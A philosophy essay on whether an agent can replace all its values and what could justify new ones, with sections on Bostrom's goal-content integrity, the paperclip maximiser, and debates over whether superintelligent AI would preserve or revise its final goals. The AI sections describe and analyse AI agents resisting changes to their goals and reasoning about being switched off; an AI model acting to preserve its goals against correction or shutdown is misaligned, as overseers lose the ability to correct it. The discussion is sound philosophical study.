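# Rebuilding a value system: whether all of an agent's values can be replaced, and what could justify the choice of new ones

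## What it means to rebuild a value system

Most changes in what people value are modest. Someone who cares about her health may give up her taste for drink, guided by a concern for health that does not change. Philosophers have also considered a more radical change, in which an agent gives up all of its values at once and chooses new ones. The topic belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. It also draws on decision theory, the formal study of rational choice.

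To select new values, an agent has to prefer some candidates to others, and whatever it bases that preference on seems to be another value that it would also have to replace. If so, an agent that had set aside all its values could only adopt new ones arbitrarily. How serious this problem is depends a good deal on what "all", "select" and "arbitrarily" mean.

### Loyalty, fairness and honesty

Ingrid works in the housing office of a small town. She holds three values: loyalty to kin (L), fairness to strangers (F) and honesty (H). Her brother applies for a flat. L requires her to move him up the list, F requires her to leave him where he is, and H requires her to tell her colleagues that he is her brother either way. She usually lets F outweigh L at work and L outweigh F at home.

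Then she comes to doubt all three. She notices that she has L because her family insisted on it, F because one schoolteacher impressed her, and H because her parents punished lying harder than anything else. These origins don't show that the values are mistaken, but she can't think of a reason to go on living by them, and she begins to wonder about living by others.

Each of the three is a value, meaning a standing commitment by which an agent ranks outcomes, actions or ways of living and takes itself to have reasons. Moods and cravings don't count because they aren't standing commitments. Ingrid's wish for coffee leads her to rank some outcomes above others, but it is gone by noon. A compulsion can last and still not be a value, since someone compelled to count stairs may rank counting above not counting but see no reason to count.

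An agent's final values are the things it values for their own sake, and its instrumental values are the things it values as means to something else. If Ingrid cares about honesty only because people trust honest colleagues, H is instrumental, and good evidence that trust has nothing to do with honesty ought to make her stop valuing it. If she would stay honest anyway, H is at least partly final (people often value one thing in both ways). Changes in instrumental values are not very puzzling, because new information can explain them while final values stay the same. One could try to explain every change this way, but while followers of fashion might want social distinction all along and keep learning which clothes provide it, a similar explanation is harder to believe of a heroin addict, whose brain the drug has altered. The puzzle about rebuilding concerns final values, and in Ingrid's case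 L, F and H are all final.

A value system consists of all of an agent's values, their relative weights, and how they support or conflict with each other. A colleague of Ingrid's might also hold L, F and H but have a different value system because he gives L priority at work. So an agent can change its value system without gaining or losing any values.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, thinks the word "system" is misleading when people apply it to their beliefs and norms. Nobody has a method for telling where one belief stops and the next begins, or for making all of them explicit, and people often discover that a commitment they took to be fundamental was superficial. This seems right about actual people. Ingrid, with her three labelled values, is a simplification, and a real person who set out to replace all her values could not be sure she had found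 them all.

Finally, a standard of selection is whatever an agent uses to prefer one candidate value system to another. Ingrid might compare candidates by how seldom their values conflict. She might ask how well they fit her firmest moral judgements, which is roughly the idea of reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting judgements and principles to one another until they are consistent. Or she might ask what her grandmother would have approved of. These standards will often rank candidates differently. A system with only one value contains no conflicts between values, so "L and nothing else" ranks above her current system by the first standard, but almost certainly below it by the second.

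### Changing one's values and having them changed

Ingrid's values could change without her choosing new ones. A drug might dull her attachment to her family. Ten years in the housing office might wear F away so slowly that she never notices. A sect might reward some of her reactions and shame others until obedience matters more to her than honesty. In cases like these, she does not change her values for a reason. An agent changes a value for a reason when something it counts in favour of the change also causes the change.

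Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1984/85), an essay on decisions that transform the person who makes them, relies on a similar contrast. For her, causes operate on the physical level, motives on the psychological and reasons on the logical. She reserves the name "opting" for a decision that is likely to alter the core of a person's beliefs and desires, that the person cannot take back, and that she knows to be of this kind when she makes it. The person also remains aware of the option she rejected, and may measure the success of her later life against it. One expects reasons to prevail in opting, whereas causes and motives usually prevail in converting. The convert sees no other viable alternative, feels compelled, and afterwards regards the old life as wrong or wicked. Someone who drifts makes only small decisions and finds out in retrospect that together they determined the course of her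 life.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. Ullmann-Margalit mentions Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who formally converted to Christianity to remove an obstacle to their careers. Their final values may have changed little. She suspects that Tolstoy, however, was converting in her sense, rather than opting, when he went to live as a peasant among peasants.

Learning something can also change a person's values without giving them a reason to change. A sociable man can permanently lose his taste for company after hearing that a friend has died, though nothing in the news counts against company. An event that gives no reason can also start a process that ends in one. Ben-Menahem describes a teenager who catches her mother secretly eating on a holy fast day. The sight proves nothing about religion, but it may raise a doubt, and thinking the doubt through may lead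 her to give up her faith for reasons she can state. Whether Ingrid will change her values for a reason therefore depends on what happens between her doubts and the change, not on what started them.

### Some values, all of them in turn, or all of them in one act

Ingrid could be planning any of three quite different projects.

She might revise some of her values. Without changing F and H, she asks whether she should keep L. She decides that a cousin's claim should not outweigh a stranger's merely because the cousin is related to her, and she replaces L with care for whoever depends on her (D).

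She might go on from there until she had revised all of them:

{L, F, H} → {D, F, H} → {D, M, H} → {D, M, K}

After replacing L, she uses D and H to examine F. Equal treatment now seems cold to her because it leaves the most dependent applicants worst off, so she replaces F with mercy (M), a readiness to give more to whoever is in most trouble. She then uses D and M to examine H. She decides that complete frankness often hurts people who can do nothing with the truth, and replaces H with kindness in what she says (K). By the end she holds none of her original values, though she had values to judge by at every step.

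Or she might try to revise all of them at once, questioning L, F and H together, relying on none of them, and exchanging the whole set for another. Only this is wholesale revision in the strict sense. Revising some values, or all of them over time, is piecemeal revision, in which the agent changes some values while holding the rest fixed and using them to judge the change.

Replacing all of an agent's values, however suddenly, is a wholesale revision only if the agent puts all of them in question. Suppose a pill would replace L, F and H with D, M and K overnight, and Ingrid takes it because, judging by F and H, she would be a better person afterwards. All her values change, but she has not carried out a wholesale revision, because she never questioned F and H, which were her grounds for taking the pill. Ullmann-Margalit's opters are in much the same position. Their beliefs and desires change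 abruptly, and the best they can do when deciding is to apply the ones they already have.

The agent has some control over how abrupt the change has to be. Ullmann-Margalit points out that people often break a big step into smaller ones that they can reverse. A couple might live together before marrying, or a professor offered a chair abroad might first teach there for a term. Ingrid could try living by D for a month. This only works where a trial is possible, and it works by turning what looked like a leap into piecemeal revision.

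It is also unclear how much "every value" includes. Ullmann-Margalit separates the general canons of rationality, such as maximising expected utility, from the particular probabilities and utilities to which a person applies them. Between these she places the way a person arrives at those probabilities and utilities, including what the person notices and treats as evidence. On her account, a big decision changes this middle level but may leave the canons unchanged. So an agent could replace L, F and H while still respecting consistency and evidence. Philosophers call these epistemic values, the values by which people judge beliefs and theories. If they count as values here, the agent has not put all its values in question.

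### Picking and choosing

Arbitrariness is often harmless, and Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser explained why in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). They define choosing as taking one alternative when the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*). A shopper who prefers tomato soup to mushroom chooses the tomato, but she has no preference among identical tins of tomato soup, so she can only pick one. According to Stone's *The Concept of Picking* (2011), when reasons don't single out an option, the agent has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. For example, the shopper's hand might go to the nearest tin.

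A selection is arbitrary, whatever the stakes, when an agent takes an option although nothing it counts as a reason favours that option over its rivals. Ullmann-Margalit stresses that the symmetry of the agent's preferences is what makes a selection a case of picking, and that not all such cases are trivial.

Ben-Menahem reports that the 1977 paper defends picking as rational in three situations. The options may be alike in every way that matters, as with the tins. They may differ enormously, but the agent cannot tell which is which, as when a treasure lies behind one of two identical doors. Or the agent could find reasons to prefer one option, say by comparing hotels for an evening, but sensibly decides it is not worth the time.

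Suppose Ingrid puts L, F and H in question together and has to pick either {D, M, K} or a value system made up of honour, self-reliance and revenge. Unlike two tins of soup, these systems would lead to different lives for her and for everyone who deals with her. If she cannot choose between them, it must be because she has suspended everything she could use to rank their differences.

The treasure example fits better, but only if one of the two systems really is the right one, as a believer in moral truth might hold. Ingrid then picks out of ignorance, and she could in principle learn enough to choose. If there is no fact about which system is right, more information would not help. The hotel example fits only if she values her time, and by hypothesis she has set that value aside too.

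In each of the three situations, picking is sensible because of something the picker already wants. The shopper is indifferent between tins, but she prefers one tin to none. If Ingrid has really suspended every value, she doesn't even prefer having some value system to having none. She isn't indifferent between the candidates either, because being indifferent means ranking them as equal, and she has no ranking. Her selection would be arbitrary by the definition above, but she would lack the kind of preference that makes picking a tin of soup reasonable.

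Ingrid could adopt a rule for breaking the tie, as people constantly do. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in his review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, gives the example of always taking the left-hand tin. A shopper adopts this rule to avoid dithering, and hardly cares which side it favours. Pettigrew contrasts it with the presumption of innocence, by which a court acquits when the evidence is balanced. A society adopts that rule because it thinks convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. Ingrid might likewise resolve to keep her inherited values whenever she has no reason to prefer others. If she has a reason for this rule, she has kept a value, and if she has none, the rule is as arbitrary as the pick it replaces.

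Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggested briefly, near the end of their paper, that picking may underlie "the very core of our being what we are". This is a plausible guess about how most people came by their values. Ingrid, for example, never chose her family or her schoolteacher. But even if the guess is right, it doesn't follow that nobody could come by their values in a better way.

### Justified to whom?

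Suppose Ingrid ends up with {D, M, K}, by whatever route. Whether the change was justified may depend on who is supposed to accept the justification.

It might be Ingrid as she was before. The change has a justification for her if L, F and H, together with what she believed at the time, favoured it. This sense matters most to someone who is still deciding, because she has only these values to decide with. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that they are enough. However conscientious a person is, she cannot predict what the new way of seeing things will be like, and she judges it from within what Ullmann-Margalit calls the prison of her present "rationality base", the beliefs and desires relative to which an action counts as rational for her. Strict wholesale revision raises a further problem, because an agent that has put all its old values in question can no longer use them to justify anything in this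 sense.

It might instead be Ingrid as she is afterwards, looking back with D, M and K. Ullmann-Margalit returned to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2006), and in a note she describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. His earlier self had preferred not to have the preferences of his later self, who approved of having them. Did he decide rightly? "Who is asking?" she replies. "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" The later self's approval is certainly worth something, but it is easy to produce, since a recruit whom a sect has trained successfully will approve of the training. Still, not every change passes even this test. If Ingrid had kept H and acquired her other new values through a deception, she might well condemn how she came by them. A 2021 post on OUPblog,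 the blog of Oxford University Press, raises the possibility of a compromise between the earlier and the later values and asks how one would strike it. Any answer has to say how much each set of values counts.

Or the justification might be for anyone at all, whatever their values, which is far more demanding. Ingrid would need considerations that her brother, the strangers on the housing list and the recruit in the sect all have reason to accept, and it is disputed whether there are any. Moral truths would qualify, if they exist and people can know them, as would norms that bind every agent simply because it acts. A less ambitious version would address only those who share certain widespread human values. Agreement between the earlier and the later Ingrid would not be enough for either version. If she had replaced F with a fiercer form of L, both might have been content, but the strangers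 on the list would still have been given no reason to accept the change.

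## Choosing values when no value is taken for granted

Ingrid has put L, F and H in question together, and she still has to settle between {D, M, K} and the system of honour, self-reliance and revenge. The argument that her selection must be arbitrary has five premises:

1. A selection that is not arbitrary rests on a standard.
2. The standard comes from the agent's old values, from the new ones, or from neither.
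3. If it comes from the old values, the agent kept something, and the revision was not wholesale.
4. If it comes from the new values, the new set vouches for itself, and its rivals can do the same.
5. If it comes from neither, it has no authority for this agent.

If all five are true, every wholesale revision is arbitrary.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, and premise 2 only sorts the possibilities. A standard that belongs to both sets goes with the old values, because Ingrid had it beforehand and never let go of it. Premise 3 is hard to deny, as the case of the overnight pill showed. (She might use H now and replace it later, but then she does not replace everything in one act.)

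Ingrid's case illustrates premise 4. The set {D, M, K} looks excellent when judged by D, because the people who depend on Ingrid would do well if she lived by it. But someone who judged by honour would find it servile and would much prefer honour, self-reliance and revenge. Each set passes when judged by its own values. This test leaves a great many candidates and removes only a few. For example, if a person's only value was obeying her grandmother, that value would fail the test if her grandmother wanted her to think for herself.

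In premise 5, a standard has authority for Ingrid if she has a reason to follow it. Suppose a stranger tells her to adopt whichever value system takes fewer words to describe. She could easily follow this rule, but she has no reason to. The same is true of "Adopt whatever best serves the survival of the species." This rule also ranks the candidates, but Ingrid has suspended all her values, so she no longer treats the survival of the species as a reason for anything.

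The conclusion is only that if all of an agent's values change, the agent won't have had a reason for selecting the new ones. It doesn't follow that the values can't all change, or that the new ones will be worse.

People often compare this kind of project to that of Descartes, who doubted every belief he could until he reached one he could not doubt, that he was thinking. The philosopher Agnes Callard denies that there is any such project for values. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, her podcast with the economist Robin Hanson, he proposes consistency as one test of a person's values. She replies that anyone who applies the test values consistency and is not questioning it. Even worrying that one's values might be wrong shows that one wants them to be right. Hanson answers that beliefs are no different, since people can question a belief only by relying on other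 beliefs. That is a fair defence of questioning some values, but it does not help someone who wants to question them all.

### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, uses similar reasoning to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. If people had this kind of responsibility, it would at least make sense to say that they could justly be sent to heaven or hell. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, so to be responsible for the act she must be responsible for how she is. Strawson thinks this requires her to have chosen, consciously and for reasons, to be that way. But she could have made that choice only if she already had some "principles of choice" (P1), by which he means preferences, values and ideals. To be responsible for what she chose by P1, she must have chosen P1 too, and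 for that she needed some earlier principles, P2. Nobody can complete the infinite series of choices this would require.

Strawson argues that we can't stop the regress by separating the self from its character and motives and supposing that it considers them and then decides independently. The self, too, decides as it does because of the way it is, or else partly by chance. Chance doesn't help, because someone whose character improved through a random event would merely be lucky. The same reply applies to the idea that Ingrid could step back from L, F and H into a bare self that has no values and still chooses. If nothing about that self inclines it to mercy over revenge, it chooses mercy by accident, and if something does, that something looks very much like a value.

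Strawson's objection is that the agent never chose P1. He doesn't deny that people change themselves, and his argument isn't about wholesale revision. A person who didn't mind having P1 unchosen could still use it to reform her life rationally, giving up only her claim to ultimate responsibility. In the five-premise argument, the problem is instead that the agent is still using P1. A single step back is enough to show this, so the argument doesn't depend on an infinite regress. The regress begins when the agent tries to fix the problem by choosing P1 as well.

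Some philosophers think Strawson asks too much when he requires responsible people to create themselves. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts this requirement. If Hartman is right, people may be responsible for acting on values they never chose, but a reasoned choice would still need something to reason from.

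### The student, his mother and the Resistance

Jean-Paul Sartre accepted that a person can have nothing to go by, but drew a very different conclusion. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* he describes a young man in occupied France who is torn between staying at home with his sick mother and joining the Resistance. Sartre thinks the young man can't work out what to do from his values or his feelings. He has to choose, and choosing an option gives it its worth. If this theory of radical choice is true, premise 1 is false, because an agent could choose without any standard and the choice would be right because the agent made it.

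Charles Taylor criticised the theory in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), and *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation* (Middelkoop, 2020) sets out his argument and tries to strengthen it. Taylor agrees that the dilemma is cruel, but only because the young man did not create the two claims on him by choosing. If he had, he could escape at any time by "declaring one of the rival claims as dead and inoperative". He can't, so his mother and his country must already matter to him in a way that isn't up to him. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. It involves judging one's desires by their worth, in words like "noble" and "just". Simple weighing only involves working out which action would satisfy more of one's desires. On Taylor's view, only someone who is already a strong evaluator can make a radical choice.

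A follower of Sartre could say that the young man gave both claims their weight by earlier choices, and that undoing those choices is as hard as breaking a habit. But if he based the earlier choices on still earlier values, the follower of Sartre faces Strawson's regress. If he based them on nothing, they were arbitrary, and the reply only moves the problem back to his childhood.

I take it that Taylor wins this exchange, though what he wins is limited.

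## Whether an agent can have a reason to give up its own values

Suppose instead that Ingrid still holds L, F and H, and someone offers her a pill that would replace them with honour, self-reliance and revenge. If she takes it, she will stop caring how strangers fare at the housing office and will treat some of them worse, so F counts against taking it. L does too, because she will expect her brother to look after himself. H also counts against it if revenge will sometimes require lies. She had no reason to adopt the new system when she had no values, and her old values all seem to give her reason to refuse it.

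The argument behind this is general:

1. A rational agent judges each of its acts by the final values it has at the time.
2. Changing a final value is one of the acts it can judge.
3. An agent that has lost a value will usually do less to realise it.
4. So a rational agent usually has a reason to keep its final values.

The argument applies whatever the agent's values are. Someone devoted to revenge would have the same kind of reason to refuse a pill that made him merciful. So the argument shows only that an agent tends to object to losing its values, not that those values are good.

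*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2017) describes a man called Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he signs up, he can't withdraw. Fernando wants the charities to have the money, but he expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give it to his children. He can't do much to prevent that change in his values, but if he signs up now, the charities will get the money anyway.

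Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied the argument to artificial agents much more capable than people. An agent is more likely to bring about what it wants now if it still wants it later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, even if it doesn't value constancy for its own sake. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and expects it in agents with almost any final goal, including an agent that only wants to count grains of sand. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals might matter more than survival to software that can copy itself or move between bodies, since losing one copy does little to hinder those goals if another copy still pursues them.

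He allows four kinds of exception. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because they won't make deals with it otherwise. It might change a goal because others have preferences about what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Or it might delete part of a complicated goal because storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. In all four cases the agent's existing goals favour the change, just as F and H favoured the earlier pill that would have made Ingrid a better person by their standards. These are good reasons to change a value, but an agent has them only because of its other values or the value it is giving up.

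### What the argument assumes

The argument works best for an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Such an agent's ranking of outcomes is fixed, because learning about the world changes which acts the agent prefers but never how it ranks outcomes. It is also explicit, because the agent knows the ranking, and complete, because the agent can compare any two outcomes, however strange.

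Ingrid's ranking probably has none of these features. If it shifts as she learns, she can't preserve it simply by refusing pills. If she isn't sure what she values, she can't always tell whether a change would be a loss or a correction. Bostrom suggests this may be why people often seem happy to let their values drift. And if L, F and H don't rank two ways of living, they give her no reason to avoid moving from one to the other.

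The argument also works better for some kinds of value than for others. If H is a wish for there to be as little lying as possible, it gives Ingrid a reason to refuse a pill that will make her lie next month. But if H is a rule that she must not lie, it gives her no reason to refuse unless she also cares about remaining a person who follows it. Taking the pill is not a lie, and by next month she will no longer have the rule. Many people hold values of both kinds, and premise 3 matters mainly for values concerned with bringing about an outcome.

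### Goals that depend on beliefs

Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that no agent with a general understanding of the world could have a completely fixed goal. He rejects what he calls the "finality argument", which he also gives in a shorter version: an agent would need a higher goal to justify changing its final goal, and by definition there isn't one.

Totschnig admits that two obvious objections don't settle whether an agent can have a reason to give up its own values. The first is that people do reorient their lives, as when someone leaves politics to look after her family. Those who think an agent can't have such a reason can reply that evolution left people with a jumble of motives, none of them truly final, and that engineers could give a machine more orderly ones. The second objection is that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence. They reply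 that this may be true only of human intelligence.

Totschnig's own objection has two parts, and the first concerns what a goal means. Bostrom's best-known example is an artificial intelligence that turns the whole universe into paper clips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Totschnig, following a point by Steve Petersen, asks whether something still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If the machine decides that it doesn't, it will stop long before using up the universe.

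An engineer might try to avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. Physicists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, and if their theories of light turned out to be confused, that would undermine the definition. He compares this to a goal that mentions phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Someone given such a goal today could read it as its author did, but then she couldn't achieve it. Or she could ask what the author would have meant if he had known modern chemistry, but people might disagree about the answer.

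Something similar could happen to Ingrid. Suppose she learns that a hospital mixed up two babies and that the man she grew up with is not her biological brother. L is loyalty to kin, but she never had to decide whether that meant the people she shares ancestors with or the people she shared a childhood with. Now she does, and either choice could arguably count as keeping the old value, so telling her to preserve L doesn't help her decide.

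This is a problem for the assumption that rankings are fixed, but it is less clear that it gives an agent a reason to abandon a value. Bostrom mentions in a note that an agent might have to translate its goal into new terms when its basic picture of the world changes, and translating a goal is a way of trying to keep it. Ingrid does not come to value revenge on either reading of "kin". Totschnig replies that an advanced agent's beliefs might change so much that its creators could not predict what it would do with the goal they gave it. He may well be right, but unpredictability is a problem for the creators, and the agent could still regard itself as having had the same goal throughout.

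The second part of Totschnig's objection is more ambitious. He thinks an agent with general intelligence would understand what goals are, and would therefore know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. It would drop any goal without that support. He calls this part "incontrovertible", but it seems weaker than the first. If F has force for Ingrid only because it serves some further value, then F was never final, and the preservation argument applies to the further value instead. If final values need no further support, understanding this gives her no reason to drop one.

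Totschnig needs a source of value outside the agent's present goals that the agent would recognise and follow. In an earlier paper he considered four places where philosophers have looked for one: the objective world, the agent's reason, its evolution and its own will. He concluded that on any of these views we should expect a general artificial intelligence to change its original goal. It is surprising that he includes the will. If an agent's will is what makes things valuable, and it already wills that there be paper clips, discovering this fact about value wouldn't give it a reason to will something else.

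### Changing goals by mistake

The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig's paper in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), which *Science and Engineering Ethics* published alongside it. Dennis also rejects the claim that a rational agent will never change its goal, but for a different reason. To be sure of avoiding such changes, an agent would need a perfect model of what its actions lead to, and that model would have to be as complex as reality. So an agent that never chose an act it believed would alter its utility function might still choose one that did.

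That is true of people too. Ingrid's job in the housing office might make her gradually lose F without noticing. But she would then have lost it without a reason, so Dennis's point matters a great deal for predicting what an agent will value, and much less for whether the agent could justify the change.

Dennis also points out that a real agent might settle for an action that is good enough, because working out the best one takes time. Some branches of artificial intelligence define a goal as a state that the system either reaches or doesn't, so that it aims at enough paper clips instead of as many as possible. This weakens the preservation argument more. If Ingrid only wants strangers to be treated reasonably well, and a new system of values would still see to that, F gives her no reason to refuse the new system. F also gives her no reason to prefer it, so as far as F goes, she could only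 pick.

Totschnig thinks that an agent isn't fully autonomous unless it can change its final goal. On this point Dennis sides with the defenders of fixed goals. She imagines a machine whose goal is always to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until it judges that there are enough, then turns to something else. Many people would call that machine autonomous, and she sees no clear reason to say they are wrong. The same seems true of a woman who cares about the welfare of others all her life but keeps changing her mind about how to promote it.

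### Reflecting on a final goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that artificial intelligence is dangerous because a superintelligence would be out of human control and could have almost any final goal, including one that led to human extinction. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than people in virtually every domain. Müller and Cannon find Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, plausible if intelligence means skill at achieving given goals. But an agent that exceeded people in every domain would also be better at thinking about goals, which people can already do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask herself whether it was worth doing, and stop.

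They say that defenders of the thesis must choose among four claims about such an agent to keep the thesis. Häggström (2021) addressed each claim in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

| Claim about the agent | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals. | False, because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can. |
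| It can reflect on them but doesn't. | It will often reflect on instrumental goals. How often it reflects on final ones is an open question and may depend on its design. |
| It reflects on them but never revises them. | Nearly right, but there are exceptions in special situations. |
| It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. | Impossible, because an artificial agent's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. |

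He defends the third row by telling the preservation argument as a story. A machine that wants as many paper clips as possible starts to wonder whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still the number of paper clips, and by that criterion it should usually keep its current goal.

The exceptions arise when other agents make it worthwhile to change. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read the paper-clip maximiser's goal. It threatens to destroy the maximiser, along with every paper clip it can find, unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser obeys, the more powerful machine will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips. Obeying would result in more paper clips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. It gives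 up its only final value completely, for a reason that comes from that value.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been simply to maximise paper clips, but to maximise them until it found something worthier by some deeper measure. This answer protects the argument by ruling out counterexamples. If every agent that revises a final goal on reflection turns out not to have had that final goal, no agent could ever prove the argument wrong, but the argument also can't be used to identify which agents have final goals of this kind. Ingrid may value fairness without condition, or she may value it until something better comes along, and only facts about Ingrid could settle which is true. In the second case,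 the deeper measure she uses to judge what is better is a value she has kept.

Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that a superintelligent player of the board game Go is supposed to be able to have, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off, and thoughts it is supposed to lack, such as that some things matter more than winning. They see no principled way to separate the two groups. Häggström replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts without being committed to accepting them. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", the claim that some things matter more than winning is false. The dispute is about whether the phrase has to mean that.

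He accepts that his case would fail if there were objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that learned them had to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. But he admits that his reply to Lindenfors is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of any kind are possible, which would be false if all three held.

### Understanding morality without caring about it

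In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals. He grants that it might understand morality better than anyone and write the best papers in ethics, but says it could still have no motive to do what those papers recommended. He reads the orthogonality thesis as separating intelligence from what an agent wants, and he counts moral reasoning as part of intelligence.

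Many philosophers accept some version of moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motivation to avoid it. Dung thinks this view offers less protection than it appears to. Internalists know that there could be a professor of ethics who is unmoved by moral arguments. They deny only that he is making real moral judgements when he calls something wrong. They could say the same about a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, and the machine would be no less dangerous. Internalism also makes it harder to hold all three of Häggström's conditions together, because if nobody counts as judging an act wrong without caring about it, intelligence alone may not be enough to make the judgement.

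People do revise their final goals, however, and Dung offers two replies to this. The first is that people's final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But then L, F and H would not be final goals, and the reply would not address values like these. Unlike breathing, being fair is something Ingrid does because she thinks she has a reason to. Dung's second reply is that machines may differ from people. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. They can train very capable systems to pursue almost any reward, even a pointless one, such as a video-game score that a player can raise by going round in circles. Dung says it is an open question whether this would still hold for the full range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

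His second reply is more plausible. It also limits what the preservation argument can establish, since it leaves open that people sometimes have reasons to revise their values, even if some machines would never have such reasons.

### When existing values don't cover a case

So far the agent's values have ranked the options, even if it was unclear how to read them. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay on whether values are malleable, thinks that real agents often lack such a ranking. Humans have limited minds and begin life without a complete list of what the world might contain, so they eventually meet something they have never considered and have no attitude toward. To deal with it they have to form an attitude, and in her view doing so changes their values.

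Ammann rejects the objection that a person who seems to gain a new value had it all along without knowing it. She argues that the objection would have to apply to every value a person ever adopts. A newborn would then need latent attitudes to abortion, capitalism and the violin, and so would already have to represent these things in some form. She also proposes a test, which is that a change in someone's values is genuine only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a strong state because it keeps violence down. If the child's early dislike of violence fits both outcomes equally well, either one involves something new.

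Suppose the town asks Ingrid whether to build on its last open land now or leave some for people who will need homes in fifty years. F requires her to treat strangers fairly, but she has never considered whether that includes strangers who don't exist yet. She could extend F to them or restrict it to the living. F doesn't yet rank these two versions of itself, so she can't object that one would realise F less well, and the preservation argument doesn't apply.

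Some agents would escape this problem. If Ingrid's only value were pleasure, she could judge any new situation by how much pleasure it contained, if she could work that out. Most new situations would have little bearing on what the grain counter values. The open-endedness argument applies mainly to agents with several fairly specific values, though that probably includes nearly everyone.

The argument also doesn't give an agent a reason to give up values it already has. It shows that a limited agent must change its value system to cope with the world, but the change need not be a replacement. Ammann distinguishes replacing a value, adding one, and refining one, and an unfamiliar case usually calls only for an addition or a refinement. When Ingrid extends F to future people, she forms an attitude where she had none, and she still cares about fairness.

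### Transformative experience

In other cases an agent has a settled preference and expects to lose it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative. Ammann explains that, in Paul's account, these experiences change a person, often including her values, permanently and fundamentally, in ways she can hardly imagine beforehand. Examples include becoming a parent, living in an entirely new culture, and coming close to death.

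These experiences cause two problems for the preservation argument. First, Ullmann-Margalit worries that nobody can judge a changed life well without knowing what it will be like. Second, the argument suggests that agents would try to avoid experiences that threaten their values, but Ammann observes that people generally don't, and that most go through at least one or two.

One of Bostrom's exceptions probably explains some of these cases. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. She may already place a final value on becoming a person who loves someone in that way, or on the experience of being a parent, which includes the change in her values. But it would be a mistake to assume that every willing parent had such a value. That would repeat the move Häggström made with Lindenfors, treating any revision as proof of an earlier value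 that allowed it.

An agent's later approval can't by itself settle whether it has a reason to give up its values. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, a woman who is thinking of writing a novel and would regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would fall short of them, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same, and she would wish she had written it because she would know that the book would have met them.

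### Weighing present and future selves

People have a good reason to defer to their later selves about beliefs. Suppose Ingrid thinks it equally likely that tomorrow's evidence will make her 90% confident of rain or 30% confident. Then she should be 60% confident today, because tomorrow she will know more. Pettigrew denies that there is a similar rule for values. Someone who expects to dislike roller coasters at ninety can rationally love them now, because the ninety-year-old will not have found out that roller coasters were bad all along.

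Pettigrew proposes that a person should give some weight to the values of each of her past, present and future selves. In standard decision theory, an agent assigns a utility to each outcome and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Pettigrew replaces the single utility with a weighted average of the utilities that the person's different selves would assign to what actually happens. His example is Aneri, who must choose between police work and a conservation job. Her present self assigns police work a utility of 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, her values will change, and her future self will assign police work 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same, and she will still assign it 5.

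Ingrid's choice about the pill has the same structure. Suppose that keeping her values scores 10 for her present self and 10 for her future self. Taking the pill scores 3 for her present self but 12 for her future self, who enjoys a life of honour and revenge. She ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives her future self a weight of 1 − w. For simplicity, assume she is certain what each option will lead to.

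| Option | Present self | Future self | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep L, F and H | 10 | 10 | 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10 |
| Take the pill | 3 | 12 | 3w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 9w |

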